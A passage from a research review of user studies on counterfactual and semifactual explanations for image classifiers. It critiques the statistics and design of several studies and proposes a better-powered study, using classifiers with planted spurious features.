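The reply shows that such explanations contain information, but it doesn't contradict the finding about people. It also uses the word "unknown" too loosely, because the second classifier had learned from 140 models that someone had already sorted into spurious and normal, all with the same planted feature. A developer who could produce such a collection would already know what to look for.

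Counterfactuals have an advantage here because the search chooses which feature to change, so the developer does not have to name it first. But people may not notice the right change. The slight shift in the Two4Two backgrounds suggests that they also notice wrong ones, and a change in blur would probably be harder to spot than a vanished tag.

### Preferences and ratings

Several recent studies measure people's opinions of an explanation instead of testing what they learned from it. Aryal and Keane ran two such studies in 2026 for their informative semifactuals, which name a second feature that keeps the outcome the same. In each, 15 people read 32 loan scenarios and chose the more useful of two explanations. The first study compared a plain semifactual, such as "even if you asked for \$65,000 you would be successful", with a version that added "as you have a fair credit score". People chose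 the longer version 69 per cent of the time when the bank had accepted the loan and 80 per cent when it had refused. In the second study, neither version mentioned the second feature, but people still preferred the semifactuals that the method rated as good, by similar margins.

The paper reports p-values below .0001 for the first study, but these must have been calculated as if the 240 choices for each outcome were independent, though the same 15 people made them. The preference is probably real, since a reason is more helpful than none. But the scenarios were written ones about loans, and Aryal and Keane leave images to future work. A preference is also poor evidence of learning. In both studies by Mertes and colleagues, people were about equally satisfied with all the explanations, but what they learned differed between explanations.

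The same limit applies to two larger studies. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated counterfactuals for tabular data on qualities such as accuracy and satisfaction. *DEXTER* (2025) generates pictures and written reports about a classifier's biases, and 100 crowdworkers rated how well each report reflected whether the classifier had a gender bias. This study is closer to a test, because the researchers had trained one classifier with the bias and one without, but judging a finished report is easier than finding the bias.

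Newer work with edited images is scarce. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) generates counterfactuals for driving scenes and lets the user choose which objects the edit may change. Zemni and colleagues report that these edits helped people anticipate a model's failures and find its biases. This result is more favourable than those for shoes and abstract animals, perhaps partly because choosing the objects limits how many things change at once.

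*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) lets people make the edits themselves. In an exploratory study of a bird classifier, a user picks a different attribute for the bird, and the picture, the explanation and the displayed prediction update together. People can test their own suspicions this way, much as a developer would. But the explanations were mock-ups prepared by the researchers, so the study can show how people use such a tool but not whether they would learn what a real classifier relies on.

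### A design for the next study

A better test of edited images could combine the strengths of these studies.

1. **Use a classifier whose features are known.** Two4Two provides this, as does a planted feature whose effect the researchers have measured. The classifier should use a spurious feature and ignore a core one. In the shoe study, knowing what makes a boot a boot was enough to answer the feature questions. If the classifier had ignored the shaft, that knowledge would have led to the wrong answer.
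2. **Include a classifier without the planted feature.** People who report the feature for both classifiers are suspicious of everything, and have not detected anything.
3. **Compare the edits with a sorted grid.** Showing nothing is too easy to beat. Each group should see the same number of pictures, as in the study by Sixt and colleagues, and there should be separate groups for counterfactuals, alterfactuals and both.
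4. **Test predictions on new pictures, without their edits.** Half of them should be pictures that the classifier gets wrong. This prevents people from reading the answer off an alterfactual or simply naming the object. The results for right and wrong answers should appear separately.
5. **Test feature judgements separately.** "Always", "sometimes" and "never" are better options than "relevant" and "irrelevant", because some features are like the parchment. A first, open question about what the classifier relies on, before any list of features appears, would show whether people can find a feature that nobody has named.
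6. **Keep people in the groups they were assigned to.** Someone who never opens an explanation, or misunderstands it, is part of the evidence about how well it works.

Such a study also needs more people. For the shoe study, Mertes and colleagues calculated that 21 people per group would be enough, based on the large effect in the forgery study. A study needs about 64 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of $d=0.5$ between two groups, and nearly 100 per group if it corrects for six comparisons. With 33 in each group, the chance is about one in two, even without the correction. Sixt and colleagues estimated that comparing one new kind of explanation with their grid would cost about £1,400 with 80 people per group.
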